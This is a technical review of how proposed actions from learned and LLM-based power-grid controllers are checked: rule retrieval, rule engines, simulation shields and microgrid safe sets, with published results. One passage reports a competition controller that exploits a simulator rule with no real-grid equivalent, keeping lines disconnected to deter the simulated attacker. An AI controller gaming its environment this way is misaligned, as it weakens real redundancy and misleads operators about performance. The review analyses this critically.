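A large knowledge graph can still be incomplete. *Local LLM Based Knowledge Graph in Power Domain Using Graph-Schema Reasoning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 149,732 entities and 139,280 relationships. The graph improved results on a public set of questions about electricity regulations by 32.42% over a language model alone. But if each relationship joins two entities, the graph has at least 10,452 separate pieces, and a program that follows relationships cannot get from one piece to another.

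Stored cases keep details that a general rule leaves out. The program describes the present situation by a list of features, such as the line that tripped and the loading of its neighbours, and looks for the past case with the smallest distance

w₁|x₁ − c₁| + w₂|x₂ − c₂| + …

where x is the present value of a feature, c its value in the past case and w its weight. The choice of features matters a great deal. Suppose switching relieved an overload one winter evening and made a similar overload worse in summer, when a neighbouring line was out for maintenance. If the list omits maintenance, the two cases may look almost identical, and the check could recommend the first as a precedent for the second.

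*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model-Based Intelligent Auxiliary Decision-Making for Transmission-Line Fault Handling*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, uses rules and past cases together to advise on line faults. The team set out to fix slow rule matching, weak links to historical cases and the unreliable suggestions of general language models. Three of its members work for the East China branch of the State Grid Corporation.

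### Finding the rule that applies

A utility's rules may fill thousands of pages, and translating all of them by hand is slow. Several groups instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the relevant passages at the time of the check and puts them in a language model's prompt. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a prompt that also includes instructions to summarise the rule, decide whether the action satisfies it and cite the supporting passage.

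The model cannot apply a prohibition that the search fails to find. *GridCodex* (2025) tested this search on grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to and running a network. It measured recall at 30, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first 30 retrieved. Plain retrieval often returned passages that were irrelevant or only partly relevant, largely because of mismatched languages and ambiguous terms. *GridCodex* refines the query in several stages and searches summaries of the documents as well as the passages. Its recall was above 0.90 in every region tested, nearly nine times that of plain retrieval, which implies that plain retrieval found only about a tenth of the relevant passages.

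Even at 0.90, the search can miss a rule when several apply. If an action falls under three rules and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 73% of the time. In the other cases, the model may give a well-reasoned verdict based on an incomplete set of rules.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, applied retrieval to dispatch in *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*. They divide the traditional evaluation of a dispatch operation into two parts, an assessment of the system's state and a comparison with operating regulations. Dispatchers do much of the comparison using their own expertise. Earlier rule-based programs automated some of it but worked poorly when regulations changed often.

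Cheng and colleagues added two components to the usual design. Operations AutoPrompt Generation converts a dispatch operation into a query suited to the search, which is necessary because an instruction to open a breaker may share hardly any words with the article that governs it. Hierarchical Document Retrieval uses the structure of the regulations to make the search more precise. This helps because a clause often makes sense only under its heading, and an exception may appear several paragraphs away from the rule it limits. When a regulation changes, the utility can update the documents without retraining the model.

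They tested the system on simulated data, real operating data from the Guangdong power grid and regulations from several countries. Its average accuracy was 90%, and it reached 93% on the Italian grid code. Each query took between 5.6 and 7.0 seconds. A five-minute dispatch step has time for 40 to 50 queries one after another, so the system is fast enough to check a single proposal.

The accuracy is a bigger problem. One verdict in ten was wrong, and the average accuracy does not show how many errors were violations accepted and how many were compliant operations rejected. If only 1% of a controller's proposals were unsafe, a check that accepted everything would be 99% accurate but catch no violations. If the 10% error rate instead applied equally to safe and unsafe proposals, the dispatcher in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals would face about 28 false rejections a day, and only one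 rejection in 12 would be correct. The system could still help a dispatcher find the relevant article, but at this accuracy it should not make the final decision.

A citation makes a wrong verdict easier to catch, because the dispatcher can read the passage. Warren, Mandati and colleagues (2026) describe a system that four companies in the American utility group Exelon use to look up distribution standards. It has to quote the standard exactly and give the page. On 932 questions with expert-verified answers, it scored 36.9% higher than a baseline version on groundedness, meaning how well the retrieved text supports the answer. However, a language model assigned the scores, and an exact quotation can still come from the wrong rule.

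Some guidelines can't be reduced to a yes-or-no check. Xiang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Secure Operation of Power Systems*, have a language model read dispatch guidelines together with current power-flow data and turn its assessment into a numerical safety score. On a 14-bus test grid, their version was more accurate and consistent than a general language model. A score shows how close the grid is to trouble, but someone still has to choose the lowest acceptable score. Scores also suit some absolute rules badly, such as the rule against energising a line while a crew is working on it.

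### Switching orders

The sequence of steps in a switching order can matter as much as the final state. To take a line out of service, an operator opens the circuit breaker, which can interrupt the current, and then the isolating switch, which generally cannot. Opening the isolating switch first can draw a dangerous arc. Both sequences leave the line disconnected, so a power-flow calculation of the final state gives the same result for each. A rule that checks which step comes first can distinguish them.

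Lai and colleagues, several of whom work for the power supply bureau in Dongguan, China, combine such rules with a model that writes the orders.

1. A rule engine, a program that applies stored rules to data, tests the incoming measurements and equipment states. If they fail, it raises an alarm and the model receives nothing.
2. The model, which has trained on past operation tickets, proposes a sequence of instructions.
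3. The rule engine scores the sequence on electrical safety, equipment compatibility, the connections of the network and compliance with operating rules.
4. A sequence that exceeds the threshold on all four goes forward. Otherwise the engine returns the rule that failed, and the model tries again.

The rules are stored in files separate from the model, so an engineer can change a rule without retraining the model. The check is also somewhat independent of the model, since the model cannot alter the rules by learning. The first step is useful because a correct rule can give a dangerous answer if the reported breaker position is wrong.

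Repeated attempts weaken the check. Suppose every sequence the model can find for a difficult situation is unsafe, and the check misses 5% of unsafe sequences. One attempt then has a 5% chance of passing. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 40%. Limiting the number of attempts and then having a person decide would contain this risk.

The measured results give little indication of how many bad orders the engine stops. Accuracy in identifying grid data reached 94.35% after 82 training iterations, and the response time was 8.2 to 8.6 milliseconds, against 8.9 to 9.7 for three other methods. A more direct test would insert known errors into real switching orders, such as two steps in reverse order or a missing earth connection, and count how many the engine caught.

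A test on historical data exposed a weakness of fixed rules. Around one date in April, the deviation after the engine's corrections swung between −40% and 60%. Lai and colleagues explain that the engine's judgments oscillate near the boundary when data do not fit the preset limits well. This is a problem because a grid under stress operates near its boundaries, where operators most need consistent judgments.

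### Operators' rules in a benchmark

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of simple operating rules more directly, in simulation. The paper presents a benchmark for learned controllers, developed with grid operators and built on the Grid2Op simulator. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps. Its survival rate is the share of the month it completes, so 1 means the grid lasted to the end.

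The benchmark includes two heuristics, or rules of thumb, from operators' practice and earlier competitions. The idle heuristic does nothing until a line exceeds 95% of its limit, then lets the agent act. The recovery heuristic uses the same threshold, but when no line exceeds it, the heuristic returns the grid to its original layout one substation at a time, starting with the substation that has changed most. Human operators prefer the original layout, and agents have difficulty learning to return to it.

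These are the average survival rates for agents that switch lines and busbars, trained with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO.

| Simulated grid | No heuristic | Idle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

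The rules helped a great deal, even though they required extra computing, so agents using them trained for fewer steps within the 48-hour limit. On the smallest grid, the agent went from failing with about a quarter of the month left to nearly completing it. On the largest, the better heuristic extended survival from about one day to eight, which is still far too short for a real grid.

Marchesini and colleagues remark that staying idle worked better than restoring the original layout. In their results, this was true for all three algorithms on the 14-substation grid, but restoring the layout worked better with every algorithm on the three larger grids. A rule that works on a small test grid may therefore be the wrong choice for a large one.

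Both heuristics control when the agent may act, but they don't check the actions it proposes. Above 95%, the agent's choice goes ahead. A grid can also fail the N-1 test below that threshold, as in the two-line example with 160 MW, where the idle heuristic does nothing. Marchesini and colleagues list exhaustive N-1 testing among the improvements that such benchmarks still need.

The benchmark's safety constraints work differently. One adds a cost of 1 whenever generation falls short of demand and another 1 whenever part of the grid becomes an island, cut off from the rest. The total must stay at zero. The other constraint counts, at each step, the lines that are overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected to prevent damage, and requires the sum over the month to stay below a threshold τ. During training, the algorithm tries to maximise

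expected reward − λ × (expected cost − τ)

where λ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts.

A constrained version of PPO often exceeded the cost thresholds even on the 14-substation grid, and its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained agents. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the training problem too hard. This result comes from one constrained algorithm on one small grid, so better methods may succeed. Even then, a penalty used in training would not block any actions once the controller is in service, whereas the idle heuristic applies at every step.

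### One set of rules as teacher and judge

Expert rules can also be used to train a controller. Xu and colleagues wrote a set of rules, the grid expert strategy, that adjusts generator outputs every five minutes to reduce the risk of overloads and keep supply equal to demand. A neural network first learns to imitate the strategy by copying recorded examples of its decisions, a method called behavioural cloning. In the next stage, called DAgger, the trainers let the network act, run the expert strategy on the situations the network reaches, and add the strategy's decisions to the training data.

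On a modified 118-node test system, the method improved computing efficiency by about 17 times and training speed by 14.5 times compared with a traditional dispatch method and reinforcement learning. The method is appealing largely because the network starts from sensible decisions and so avoids random exploration.

Suppose a utility then used the same expert strategy as the check, accepting only decisions that matched it. In an invented run of 1,000 decisions, the strategy is wrong in 20 cases, say because it overlooks a voltage problem, and the controller copies all 20 errors. The controller departs from the strategy in another 30 cases, 10 of them unsafe and 20 sound. The check rejects all 30 departures but accepts the 20 copied errors. It therefore catches 10 of the 30 unsafe decisions, a coverage of 33%, and blocks 20 sound ones.

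With more training, the controller might imitate the strategy perfectly. Agreement would then rise from 97% to 100%, and the check would reject nothing. Coverage would fall to zero, because the strategy recommends all 20 of the remaining unsafe decisions. The rate of agreement would therefore be a misleading measure of safety.

The utility could still use the expert strategy to test whether the network had copied it faithfully, especially in unusual conditions. To test whether the strategy itself is right, the utility needs another source of knowledge. A full contingency analysis is a good candidate because Xu and colleagues designed their grid model to avoid that calculation. Work permits and switching procedures would also help if the training rules did not include them. Checking a language model controller also requires a separate source of knowledge, since a second copy of the same model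 reading the same regulations may misread them in the same way.

### Gaps, conflicts and upkeep

Every rule check needs a default for cases that no rule covers. Accepting by default lets through any danger that nobody wrote down, while rejecting by default sends every new situation to the dispatcher. Long records only partly reduce the problem, because a fault that occurs once in 50 years on average has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from 20 years of records.

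Rejecting unfamiliar actions is especially harmful for topology actions, which change the network's layout. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators now make these changes by hand, guided by past practice, while a single substation in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. A learned controller is attractive partly because it may find good configurations that people have never tried. A check that accepted only recorded configurations would block nearly all of these along with the mistakes.

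Rules can also contradict each other. One may require a generator to stay off for four hours after a shutdown, while another requires the operator to restore reserve capacity within 30 minutes. If that generator is the only reserve available, no action satisfies both. Lai and colleagues set priorities among rules so the engine can resolve these conflicts, but people have to choose the priorities, preferably before an emergency. A set of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs that might conflict, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

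Keeping rules outside the model makes them easier to change, but someone still has to notice when a regulation changes, retire the old version, and retest the rules that depend on it. Otherwise, a retrieval system can accurately quote a voltage limit that is out of date.

Researchers have measured running time and, less consistently, accuracy. RL2Grid also shows how much longer a simulated grid survives when a particular rule is in force. The main results of these studies do not include how often rules block sound but unfamiliar actions, how often rules conflict, or how many staff hours upkeep takes. A utility could estimate part of the rate of blocked sound actions at little expense by running the check over a year of actions that its dispatchers carried out without incident and reviewing every rejection. Testing sound actions that no dispatcher has tried would require a simulator.

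## Testing each action in a simulator one step ahead

A simulator can test an action that no dispatcher has tried, because it calculates the resulting power flows and doesn't need a precedent. Most research on this kind of check uses Grid2Op, which RTE built for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Agents in these competitions are allowed to simulate an action before deciding whether to take it.

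### The competitions and their rules

Van der Sar and colleagues describe how the tasks quickly grew harder. In 2019, an agent had to run a 14-substation grid for a month by switching lines and busbars. The 2020 grid had 36 substations and planned maintenance, and the number of possible busbar actions rose from fewer than 200 to almost 67,000. Later that year, the organisers added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, as well as a second track on a 118-substation grid. In the 2022 edition, repeated in 2023, renewables supplied 40% of the energy and fossil fuels less than 3%.

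*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which a line may stay above its limit for three consecutive steps, or 15 minutes, and trips if the overload continues. A line at more than twice its limit trips immediately. After switching a line or substation, an agent must wait three steps before switching it again.

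The simulation function takes a proposed action and a forecast of demand and generation, solves the power flow, and returns the predicted load ratio ρ of every line without changing the grid the agent is running. The environment handles voltage control and balances generation with demand, so agents and any checks built on the same rules deal mainly with overloads and lost connections.

### Ranking and rejecting candidates

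Ten of the 12 competition entries that van der Sar and colleagues compare use the simulation function. One of the 2019 winners simulated the few actions that its neural network rated highest and took the best. The agent that won both tracks in late 2020 similarly used a network to propose likely actions, then chose among them by simulating line loads. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that this selection stage is not differentiable. The usual training method has to trace an error back through each calculation, which this stage prevents, so the designers used black-box optimisation.

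Ranking and rejecting can give different results from the same predictions. If three candidates would leave the highest ρ at 1.20, 1.10 and 1.05, an agent that ranks them takes the third. A check with a limit of 1.0 rejects all three, and the outcome then depends on the fallback.

Some agents did well using simulation without learning. In 2022 the second-placed entry searched a list of 314 busbar actions by brute force and used an optimiser for generation. The third-placed entry picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and at each step chose the option that lowered the highest ρ the most.

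*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on the 36-substation grid with the opponent. The rule-based agent waits until a line exceeds 90% of its limit, then simulates the actions on a shortlist and chooses the one with the lowest predicted maximum ρ. The learned agent first imitated the rule-based one and then trained by reinforcement learning. Its network ranks the same actions, and the program goes down the ranking until it finds a suitable one.

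| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Rule-based, 208 actions | 38.44 |
| Rule-based, with 300 more actions chosen to withstand a line outage | 41.88 |
| The same, also returning to the original layout in calm periods | 48.90 |
| Learned, with the same 508 actions and layout rule | 49.12 |

An agent that completes every scenario scores 80. Each mean score covers 30 random seeds, and the difference between the last two agents is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.85). Lehna and colleagues attribute a large part of the score to rules the agents share, such as reconnecting lines and simulating actions before taking them. The learned agent's clear advantage was that it usually found a suitable action sooner. However, it succeeded under every seed in only four of the 24 scenarios, so simulating each action still left many failures.

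### Malik's shield

In these agents the simulation is part of choosing an action. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, separates the two. The agent proposes an action, and a shield simulates it one step ahead. The shield accepts the action if

max ρ̂ ≤ ρₘₐₓ

where ρ̂ is the predicted load ratio of a line, the maximum covers all lines, and ρₘₐₓ is the threshold. Otherwise the shield substitutes another action.

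The paper's main text and appendix describe the substitution differently. In the main text, the threshold is typically 1.0, and the shield searches a small set of actions for the safe one that changes the fewest controls relative to the proposal. In the appendix, the threshold is 0.98, and the shield replaces the proposal with doing nothing. Only the main-text design could actively relieve an overload.

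Malik trained the agents on the 14-substation grid and stopped each run after 200 steps, or about 17 hours. Some agents were hierarchical, with an upper level that chose a goal for the network's layout and a lower level that carried it out. In the stress test, Malik forced a line out of service. The large-grid test used agents that had trained only on the small grid.

| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Highest ρ, average over runs | Rejections per run |
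|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Unshielded | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Small grid, normal | Shielded | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Small grid, normal | Random actions, shielded | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Small grid, forced outage | Unshielded | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, forced outage | Shielded | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced outage | Hierarchical, shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Unshielded | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
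| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, unshielded | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, shielded | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The forced-outage test gives the best evidence for the shield, since shielded runs lasted roughly three times as long on average as unshielded ones. But shielded runs averaged 158 steps, so some still failed. If those ended around step 50, the average for unshielded runs, about 28% of the shielded runs failed, or five or six of the 20.

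Malik calls safety "a runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step whatever the agent proposes. But the highest ρ was 1.14, so the condition did not always hold. The outage may have caused the overload before the shield could act, the forecast may have been wrong, or an accepted action may have led to the overload several steps later. Malik does not distinguish between these causes, which would need different remedies.

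The shield in the appendix could also prolong an overload. Suppose a line is at ρ = 1.14 and the agent proposes an action that would bring it down to 1.02. Because 1.02 is above the threshold, the shield rejects the action and does nothing, which leaves the line at 1.14. A better rule for a grid that is already overloaded would compare the proposed action with doing nothing and accept it if it is clearly better.

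Rejections explain little of the hierarchical agent's perfect survival, since the shield intervened only 0.25 times per run, or about once in 800 steps. The forced-outage test did not include the hierarchical agent without its shield, so it cannot show whether those few interventions mattered. A variant with a filter in the style of control barrier functions, which are meant to keep a system inside a safe region, also lasted all 200 steps without rejecting any actions.

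All four agents survived to the end on the large grid, so survival doesn't distinguish them. The plain unshielded agent had almost the same highest ρ as the full system (0.88 against 0.87), which is hard to reconcile with Malik's conclusion that such agents are insufficient for safety-critical control. The test may have been too short. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) found that an agent that did nothing survived an average of 847 steps on the 14-substation grid, more than four times the length of Malik's runs. A do-nothing agent would have been a useful comparison in all of Malik's tests.

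It would have been especially useful because, according to the appendix, the agents could only do nothing or disconnect a single line. The main text also lists reconnection, redispatch and busbar changes. If the appendix is right, the shield was never tested on the hard choice among thousands of busbar layouts that makes learned controllers attractive.

The preprint also looks unfinished. It still contains an instruction to replace two figures with charts from a draft. It describes the large grid as having 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the grid with 59 lines is the 36-substation one. The results on the small grid are averages of 20 or 30 runs, with no measure of spread, and the default elsewhere is five runs. Malik also does not explain how a network with one output per action, trained on a grid with 20 lines, could choose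 among the actions of a larger grid. The results are worth following up, but a utility should not rely on them.

### An overload that arrives late

Malik's normal test gives another reason for caution. With a random agent, the grid lasted only about half of the 200 steps on average, even though the shield tested the agent's actions. If the agent could only disconnect lines, it may have removed them one at a time until too few were left, since each removal was harmless at the next step.

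A single switching action can have the same effect. Suppose the two lines from the earlier example, each with a limit of 100 MW, together carry 90 MW at 17:00, and demand is rising by 3 MW every five minutes. The controller proposes to open line B, perhaps to relieve a line elsewhere, which would leave line A to carry the full load.

| Time | Total flow (MW) | ρ on line A, both lines in service | ρ on line A, line B open |
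|---|---|---|---|
| 17:05 | 93 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 17:10 | 96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 17:15 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 17:20 | 102 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 17:25 | 105 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 17:30 | 108 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 17:35 | 111 | 0.56 | 1.11, line trips |

A one-step check predicts ρ = 0.93 and accepts the action, but the overload begins at 17:20. Under the 2026 competition rules, line A trips at 17:35 and the city loses its supply.

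Reconnecting line B before then would solve the problem, but a controller limited to disconnections could not do this. The shield with a threshold of 0.98 would not help either, because from 17:10 it would predict ρ = 0.99 or more at the next step, reject any further switching and substitute inaction until the blackout.

Checking four steps ahead would reveal the overload before the controller opened line B. An N-1 test at the first step would too, because losing line A with line B open would cut off the city. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) make the general point that an operator's action affects both the future state of the grid and the actions available later. Malik lists delayed overloads among the reasons to extend the shield to several steps.

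### Looking further ahead

The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulates each candidate over two steps, assuming that it does nothing after the first. To make such a short simulation sensitive to delayed trips, its score takes account of how long a line has been overloaded. Each overloaded line adds a cost of

200 × (1 + 3 × min(κ, 3) / 3) × (ρ − 1)²

where κ is the number of consecutive steps the line has spent above its limit. A line at ρ = 1.1 adds a cost of 4 in its first overloaded step and 8 in its third. The controller therefore tries harder to relieve the line that is closer to tripping.

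An additional safeguard looks eight steps, or 40 minutes, ahead. It operates when a line is already overloaded and the simulated grid fails within that time under the chosen action. It then searches for a topology action that keeps the grid running longer than either the chosen action or doing nothing. In the two-line example, it would not stop the switching at 17:00, but it could start looking for a remedy at 17:20, with 15 minutes left.

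Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the safeguard's effect by running the same 764 week-long scenarios with and without it on a 118-bus grid. The full controller completed 706 scenarios, and the version without the safeguard completed 688. The controller completed 34 scenarios only with the safeguard and 16 only without it. Such a difference would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.015), but the 16 scenarios completed only without the safeguard show that an action that keeps the grid running longer in simulation can still lead to a worse outcome.

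Zetto and colleagues look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play chess and Go. The search builds a tree of possible futures by simulating one action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. It adds branches only at states where a line is near its limit, so one branch can skip many calm steps. At each branching point it tries the action with the highest value of

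Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

where Q is the average reward the action has earned in the search so far, P is the probability that a neural network assigns to it and c is a constant. The second term directs effort to actions that the search has seldom tried. With c = 1, P = 0.2 and 100 visits in total, an action tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.2, and one tried 49 times gets 0.04.

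On the 14-substation grid, the best version of the tree search survived 98.43% of the 8,064 steps on average, compared with 91.80% for the best agent without a tree search. Most of that gain came from changing the reward. With its original reward, the tree search survived 92.83% of the steps, only about one point more than the agent without it. Zetto and colleagues then replaced that reward with one based only on survival, which gave 1 for each step survived and 0 for failure.

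A learned prediction of the distant future would take less computation than a long simulation, but Krame Kadurha and colleagues had little success with one. They trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive an outage 40 to 200 steps later. The classifiers ranked a candidate with a good outcome above one with a bad outcome 57% to 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another approach is to compute a safe set in advance, so that testing the next state also covers a longer period.

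### The cost of more simulation

The time a simulation check takes is roughly

candidates × contingencies × time steps × time per power flow

Published times help to estimate the last term. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report 17,384 seconds of computing for 208 week-long scenarios, of which the controller completed 184. That is 41 to 47 milliseconds per decision, depending on how early the other 24 ended. Since a decision can involve many power flows, the 50 milliseconds per power flow assumed earlier for the Chinese trial is probably an overestimate for a grid of this size.

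| Check | Candidates | Contingencies | Steps | Time at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no outages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 s |
| One proposal, each of 186 lines lost in turn | 1 | 186 | 1 | 9.3 s |
| The same, eight steps ahead | 1 | 186 | 8 | 74 s |
| A shortlist, no outages | 208 | 1 | 1 | 10.4 s |
| A longer shortlist, ten outages | 508 | 10 | 1 | 4.2 min |
| Every busbar action on the 36-substation grid, ten outages | 66,918 | 10 | 1 | 9.3 hours |

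As in the estimate for the Chinese trial, a five-minute step is long enough for one thorough test but not for thousands. Several processors can simulate different outages at the same time, because each outage is a separate calculation. Successive time steps are harder to divide among processors, because each starts from the result of the one before.

Average times also obscure the slowest decisions, which matter most. In the same tests, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds. If a check repeated the whole decision for each of 186 outages, 0.77 seconds would become 2.4 minutes and 10.2 seconds would become nearly 32 minutes, which is more than six steps. Difficult situations probably take the longest because they leave more candidates to consider.

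A learned agent can reduce simulation time by shortening the list of actions to test. Lehna and colleagues describe a network trained to imitate the rule-based agent. It picked the same action as that agent only 37% of the time, but the rule-based agent's choice was among the network's top 20 in 92% of cases. Simulating those 20 would take one second, compared with 10.4 seconds for all 208.

Lehna and colleagues also moved much of the outage testing to an earlier stage. Their N-1 search simulates each busbar action with the loss of each line in a chosen group, records the highest predicted ρ, and selects the action for which that value is lowest. If action X gives ρ = 0.85 on the intact grid but 1.30 after an outage, and action Y gives 0.92 and 0.99, the search selects Y. They used this search to select the 300 extra actions, which raised the rule-based agent's score from 38.44 to 41.88.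 An action that coped with outages under the conditions used in the search may still fail under current grid conditions, so a live check would have to repeat the test.

De Mol and colleagues remove risky actions altogether. On the 14-substation grid, they kept only busbar layouts that avoid an automatic blackout if any one line is lost, which cut the list from 178 actions to 73. This requires no extra computation when the controller makes a decision, but it does not test whether the remaining lines would be overloaded. A shorter list can also exclude useful actions. When Zetto and colleagues tried a similar restriction, their agent learned less reliably with 82 actions than with 203. They suggest that the shorter list lacked some of the unusual layouts that help in extreme congestion.

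### When the simulation is wrong

Grid2Op's simulation function relies on forecasts, so its predictions are not exact even though the same program runs the test grid. A threshold of 0.98 allows the flow to exceed the prediction by about 2% before the line is overloaded. In the two-line example with line B open, 2 MW of unexpected demand would use up that margin.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' forward model also leaves out unannounced outages, so a candidate action can pass an eight-step simulation and then fail as soon as the opponent disconnects a line. An N-1 test addresses this more directly than a longer look-ahead, because it assumes an outage whether or not the forecast includes one.

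Checking a proposal with a different model from the one that generated it can catch some of its errors. Krame Kadurha and colleagues generate some candidates with the fast DC approximation, then test them with the full power-flow equations. When they ran a published DC-based optimiser on its own, it completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. The optimiser was useful inside their controller, which acts on its proposals only after a simulated check. Removing the optimiser reduced the completed scenarios from 706 to 631. The controller has many other parts, so the check alone does not explain its better results.

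The same project also had a modelling error. On the competition platform, the controller computed its fast estimates from a copy of the grid that the platform never updated, so the estimates described the original layout even after the controller had switched lines. The later test with full equations could reject any bad actions the estimates let through, but it could not recover good ones they had screened out.

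A controller can also exploit simulator rules that have no equivalent on a real grid. In the 2026 competition, the opponent abandons an attack on a region if any of the lines it may attack there is already out of service. To prevent attacks, the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of three regions. Over the 764 scenarios, this policy reduced the attacks carried out from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. The controller does not simulate these disconnections before making them, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that some may be unsafe. They also warn that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy.

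## Computing safe limits in advance for microgrid dispatch

A one-step simulation can miss a delayed overload, and simulating further ahead for every proposed action takes more computing time. For some networks, engineers can instead calculate in advance a safe set, which contains the conditions that would allow the network to survive a particular emergency. The check then only tests whether a proposed action keeps the network inside that set.

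The method suits a microgrid, a small network of generators, batteries and consumers that can run connected to the main grid or alone. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) applies it to a learned controller that decides how much power to store and how much to buy or sell. A controller that only minimises cost may run the batteries down, leaving consumers without power if the main grid fails. Eichelbeck and colleagues therefore require every action to leave the microgrid able to run alone, or "islanded", for a set time (one hour in their experiment).

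### Working backwards from the end of an outage

The calculation, known as backward reachability, starts at the end of the outage.

1. At that moment, any battery charge within the equipment's limits is acceptable.
2. The program finds every charge one step earlier from which the batteries could supply the microgrid for that step and still finish with an acceptable charge.
3. It discards any charge outside the batteries' own limits.
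4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches the start of the outage. The charges that remain are the safe set.

Suppose a lossless battery holds up to 10 kWh, and the consumers use 2 kWh more each hour than their solar panels produce. The microgrid must survive a three-hour outage.

| Moment | Charges from which the microgrid can survive the rest of the outage |
|---|---|
| End of hour 3 | 0 to 10 kWh |
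| Start of hour 3 | 2 to 10 kWh |
| Start of hour 2 | 4 to 10 kWh |
| Start of hour 1 | 6 to 10 kWh |

At least 6 kWh must therefore remain after any action. A remaining charge of 4 kWh would pass a check that simulated only the first hour, but the battery would be empty after two hours.

In general, the program computes

Xₜ₋₁ = A⁻¹(Xₜ ⊕ (−B)Uₜ₋₁) ∩ X_limit

where Xₜ is the set of safe charges at time t and X_limit is the set of charges the batteries can hold. U is the set of battery outputs that would balance supply and demand without the main grid, B converts an output into a change in charge, and A accounts for the charge that batteries lose while idle. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. In the example, the program adds 2 kWh to the range from 0 to 10, which gives 2 to 12, and the battery's capacity cuts this back to 2 to 10.

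With several batteries, the safe set has one dimension per battery. If the program stored it as an ordinary flat-sided shape, the time needed to compute the addition would grow exponentially with the number of batteries. Eichelbeck and colleagues use a more compact description, the constrained zonotope, for which the time grows only polynomially.

The safe set also changes during the day. The microgrid may need almost no reserve before a sunny hour but a large one on a winter evening. A fixed reserve would always have to be large enough for the worst hour, so recomputing the set frees energy for trading.

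### The nearest permitted action

Suppose the battery holds 9 kWh and the controller proposes to sell 5 kWh, which would leave only 4. A check that could only accept or reject would block the whole sale. Eichelbeck and colleagues use a shield that finds the permitted action closest to the proposal, a method called projection. It chooses the action *u* that minimises

‖a − u‖²

where *a* is the proposed action. The chosen action must respect the power limits, balance supply and demand, and lead to a charge in the next safe set. In the example, 9 − *u* must be at least 6, so *u* can be at most 3. The squared distance (5 − *u*)² is then smallest at 3, and the battery sells 3 kWh. A proposal to sell 2 kWh would go through unchanged.

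With more than one battery, the formula spreads the correction across them. Suppose the same 9 kWh sits in two batteries, either of which can supply the consumers, and the controller proposes to sell 4 kWh from the first and 1 kWh from the second. The nearest permitted action is to sell 3 kWh from the first and none from the second, because cutting each sale by 1 kWh gives a squared distance of 2, while cutting only the first sale by 2 kWh gives 4. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that one battery may be older or more expensive to use.

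The nearest permitted action may therefore not be the best one. Reviewing earlier work in *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Shengren, Vergara and colleagues (2023) note that projection can degrade a controller's performance. They propose applying the limits while the controller is choosing an action. Their trained network estimates the long-run value of each action, and an optimisation program searches for the permitted action with the highest value. If the controller would otherwise sell 5 kWh but may sell only 3, projection would sell 3 kWh, while this search might find that it is better to keep all the energy and sell it later at a higher price.

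Shengren and colleagues' method enforces limits on the action itself, such as power balance and how fast a generator can change its output. It would still need a safe set or something similar to protect a reserve for an outage.

### A household with two batteries

Eichelbeck and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated household with a solar panel, two identical batteries and a connection to the main grid. Each battery could hold between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh and deliver up to 3.5 kW. The demand and solar data came from 220 days of measurements. The team used 100 of those days for training and set aside 20 for evaluation. The controller made a decision every minute.

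They compared three arrangements over 50 simulated days. In the first, a controller trained and ran with the full shield. In the second, the same controller ran with a shield that enforced power balance and the battery limits but not the islanding rule. In the third, a different controller never had the islanding rule in its shield but received a penalty in training whenever it broke the rule.

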